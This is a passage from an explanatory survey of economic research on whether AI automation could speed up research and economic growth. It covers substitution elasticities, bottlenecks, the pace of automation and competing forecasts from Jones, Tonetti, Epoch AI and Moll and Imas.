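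Whitfill and Wu estimated θ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, in two ways and got opposite results. With raw computing power as the input, θ was 2.58, so researchers could easily replace it. When they instead used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, θ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

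The results differ because AI models grew quickly. The price of computing fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought far more computing per employee, which suggests that it easily substitutes for workers. But if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each test requires more computing power every year. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not replace experiments with people.

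Whether software research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends on the choice between the two versions. If θ is above 1, the condition is r > 1, as in the original software example. If θ is below 1, acceleration without limit requires β < 0. But then a constant number of human researchers could already have produced it, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The version with experiments relies on weaker data. AI companies rarely publish how they divide computing power between research and training. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes a constant number of large experiments, and that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Once the calculation adjusts for training compute, the estimate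 depends only on whether staff numbers moved with relative prices.

The estimate for raw computing power is also fragile, falling to 1.49 when the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

The pace of AI research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Research then moves faster, but the bottleneck remains because adding researchers still does not increase the number of tests the company can run. AI could loosen this limit by continually getting better at learning from smaller tests.

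Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, by the estimate cited earlier. If computing power makes up the rest and the number of chips is fixed, unlimited AI researchers could, by a rough calculation, raise research effort at most 1.5-fold with θ at 0.5, and 2.6-fold with θ at 0.7. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* takes the 0.7 figure from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concludes that a bottleneck of this strength would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold, but concedes that nobody has a good estimate of θ for AI research.

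### Which research tasks AI takes over

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes, telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. In the model, the speed of research depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

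He sets θ to 0.5 in his main examples, which makes research effort a harmonic average of the work done on each task. Low values dominate this kind of average. The harmonic average of 1 and infinity is 2, so if half of all tasks became infinitely productive and nobody changed jobs, research would only become twice as fast.

The table shows how much faster research becomes in his examples, where machines initially perform half the tasks and account for a third of spending.

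| Change | Speed of research (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 |
| AI makes half of the present machine tasks infinitely productive | 1.44 |
| Machines take over all human tasks but are no more productive than now | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

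Automating a wider range of tasks therefore speeds up research more than making machines extremely good at a few. For research to become ten times as fast, machines would have to take over at least about half of the tasks that people now do, however capable the machines were. If they took over 60% of the tasks, they would also have to be about 100 times as productive as today. If they took over 80%, they would have to be only about ten times as productive. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. Drug development and particle physics would speed up much less because they depend on experiments.

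These figures are for the initial speed-up. Jones treats the rising difficulty of finding new ideas separately, and expects it to reduce later gains in economic growth and computer chips.

His value for θ comes from a study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found an elasticity below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they estimated it from differences between the people on each team, and people may combine with one another differently than with AI.

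Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a large statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. Jones (2026) makes the same argument about the whole economy in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. By his figures, computing per dollar has improved by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while total factor productivity has only about tripled.

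These examples show that a narrow improvement doesn't necessarily speed up everything else. They are weaker evidence about the size of θ, because ideas may have been getting harder to find at the same time, so economics might have slowed considerably without computers. Statistical software also automated only a few of an economist's tasks, whereas AI might take over many.

### How fast AI must take over the remaining tasks

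The ceiling set by tasks that aren't automated rises as AI takes on a larger share of tasks. Davidson and colleagues therefore argue that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

The ceiling formula gives a simple version of this speed condition. Suppose AI takes over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year. With θ at 0.5, the ceiling on research effort rises by 2%/(1−0.5), or 4% a year. If AI workers are plentiful, this helps research as much as adding 4% more human researchers each year. With an r of 0.32, technology then grows by 1.3% a year, the same rate as in the earlier example with a growing human workforce.

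So automation at a constant rate produces steady growth. For growth to accelerate, better technology must also speed up automation. Let a be the percentage by which the share of tasks left to people shrinks when technology improves by 1%. That improvement raises the ceiling by a/(1−θ) percent, which eventually improves technology by a further r × a/(1−θ) percent. Growth accelerates if

r × a > 1 − θ

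If r is 1.2 and θ is 0.5, a must be greater than 0.42, which means each doubling of technology has to automate at least a quarter of the tasks people still do. AI labour must also increase fast enough to do the automated tasks, so with a fixed number of chips, r must still be above 1. Tadepalli's model has the same two requirements, which he calls capability and efficiency.

The speed condition cannot hold indefinitely if some research tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks can never be automated and θ is 0.5, automation can raise research effort to at most 400 times its original level. After that, effort can grow only if human researchers become more numerous or more productive, and β slows progress as it did before AI. The economy could still change greatly before research effort reaches that limit.

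### From faster research to higher output

Faster research does not raise output in proportion either, because the economy has its own bottlenecks. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products become cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Industries where productivity barely rises, such as education or restaurants, then make up more of the economy and slow its growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

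Suppose an economy has two equally large sectors. AI raises productivity growth in one to 20% a year, while the other stays at 1%. If the elasticity of substitution between their products (θ) is 0.5 and no workers or machines move between sectors, the economy initially grows by 10.5% a year. After 20 years, the fast sector accounts for about 2% of spending, and growth has fallen to 1.4%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much American output would rise if one part of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2% of output. With θ at 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise total output by only 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise total output by 50%. That gain would be under 20% if θ were 0.3, but output would more than triple if θ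 were 0.75.

Unlike the calculation of the ceiling on research effort, these calculations assume that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. They also exclude any effect of better software or cheaper thinking on research and further automation.

### What automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much American growth has depended on giving new tasks to machines. They suppose that machines kept improving at their actual pace after 1950, but that firms used them only for the tasks machines already did in that year. In that case, 87% of the growth in private business TFP between 1950 and 2023 disappears.

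By one estimate, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and they improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had kept only the original third, they would have become so good at it that further improvement hardly mattered, and their share of national income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. Growth continued because firms kept moving tasks from people to machines, which improved faster.

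The exact percentage is uncertain. Nobody keeps a record of which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge which were automated in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". The estimate also assumes that θ is 0.3. If θ is 0.1, the loss falls to 57%, and if it is 0.5, the loss rises to 134%, which would mean productivity had fallen since 1950. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, most of the measured advantage of machines disappears.

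Jones and Tonetti then use the same model to project growth, setting λ to 1 and β to 3, which is close to Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate. In the model, automation speeds up the production of both goods and ideas, and new ideas make more tasks worth automating.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly advantage of machines over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
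| Growth of the economy | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower projection, it makes almost no difference for the first 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. The difference appears only when machines have taken over nearly all the other tasks. If people keep some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5% a year.

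In an earlier draft from January, Jones and Tonetti used a higher elasticity (θ = 0.5) and projected that output in 2060 would be 19% above trend. The slow acceleration therefore does not come only from choosing the lower elasticity.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that machines must take over the vast majority of these weak links before growth speeds up much. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to this view of bottlenecks.

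### Why the pace of automation matters so much

Some critics object more to the projected pace of automation than to the idea of bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the projections whose fastest case has growth reaching 13% by 2040. It expects at least 30% by then, because it expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine.

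In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if capital's share of income is stable, automating a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year raises output per worker by about x/(1−θ) a year. Private business has historically automated 1.7% of its remaining tasks a year, which accounts for annual growth of 2.4% if θ is 0.3. Growth of 10% would require firms to automate about 7% of the remaining tasks every year, roughly four times the historical pace.

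The same arithmetic helps explain why Epoch AI's *GATE* model predicts fast growth despite including bottlenecks too. With its elasticity of about 0.6, automating 30% of tasks can raise the economy's effective labour about 2.4-fold. If that happens within a few years, growth is very rapid over that period. Potlogea and Ho were themselves surprised by how much growth the model produced well before full automation.

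If a projection assumes that automation will continue at its historical rate, that assumption determines much of the result. But assuming faster automation is also a strong assumption, because firms have to reorganise their work and build equipment as well as buy access to an AI model.

### Whether research is the main route to growth

Epoch AI's article on broad automation argues that AI will raise output mainly by doing ordinary work rather than research. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to research by private firms, and Epoch AI adds about the same for public research. Research would then explain only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from more capital per worker, and much of the rest from causes such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing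 knowledge.

According to the article, a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably around five times as much as a 1% increase in research. Even if research caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the effect of labour would still be twice as large as that of research.

Comparing 1% increases in labour favours ordinary work partly because there is so much more of it. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If a 1% increase in general labour raises output five times as much as a 1% increase in research labour, but takes 20 times as many workers, each added worker raises output about four times as much in research. Research also needs equipment, which reduces this advantage, and its benefits take longer to arrive. Even so, while AI workers are scarce, research could be the best use of them for society. Companies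 might choose otherwise because, as Epoch AI points out, they capture only part of the value of their research.

Epoch AI also argues that most research jobs are hard to automate. It examined 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six, and the others involved work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it used GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks of 12 research occupations. It concludes that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, so broad automation would come before full automation of research.

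The argument fits laboratory science better than AI research, which is done almost entirely on computers. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic suggests that AI research may speed up well before most other work. AI companies would still need chips for their experiments, and Epoch AI argues that producing enough chips would require AI throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably beyond it.

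Epoch AI argues that a much larger economy might grow at least ten times as fast as today's by reinvesting its output in machines and learning from producing more. Its forecast depends on AI replacing labour across the economy, whether or not research is automated first.

### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) doubt that broad automation will happen quickly. They are very optimistic about AI's abilities and accept that standard growth models allow explosive growth, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, while stressing that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

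An economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6%, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and 100 times as large in 30. Most people would probably predict much slower growth if asked how rich the economy will be in 15 years than if asked for a growth rate.

In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce, instead of moving their spending to those that still need human work or scarce materials.
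- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

The first two requirements are examples of the bottleneck problem. If restaurants, care and construction still need people, cheaper software will not make the whole economy grow as fast as the software industry. Some welfare gains may also not show up in GDP. The risk of cyber incidents fits Charles Jones's warning that weak links can speed up AI's harms even as they delay its benefits, because damage to a single link can do great harm.

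Investment could limit growth even without human bottlenecks. In an economy where machines did all the work, growth would equal the share of output invested times the output per dollar of capital, minus the depreciation rate. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with an investment share of 20%, depreciation of 5% a year, and capital worth 2.5 years of output, which would give growth of only 3% a year. To reach 10%, the economy would have to invest 37.5% of its output, or each dollar of capital would have to produce almost twice as much as now.

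Both changes are possible, and they make the strongest case for faster growth. High returns to automation would encourage firms to invest more, and AI could make machines cheaper and more productive. Even with uncertain investors and the other obstacles that Potlogea and Ho tested, growth in *GATE* passed 10% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks and regulation, and concluded that none decisively ruled it out. But they assume AI that can broadly replace human labour, and Moll and Imas doubt that this will happen across the economy within 15 years.

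The list of requirements is also stricter than necessary. Machines that build more machines can speed up growth without an explosion in technology, so research does not have to be automated if production is automated quickly enough. Growth can also exceed 10% for a few years without every service being automated. In the two-sector example, growth starts at 10.5% even though half of the economy barely improves, but it does not stay at that rate for long.

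Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached 12%, far above their baseline of 4–5%, so the outcome may not show whether double-digit growth was possible.
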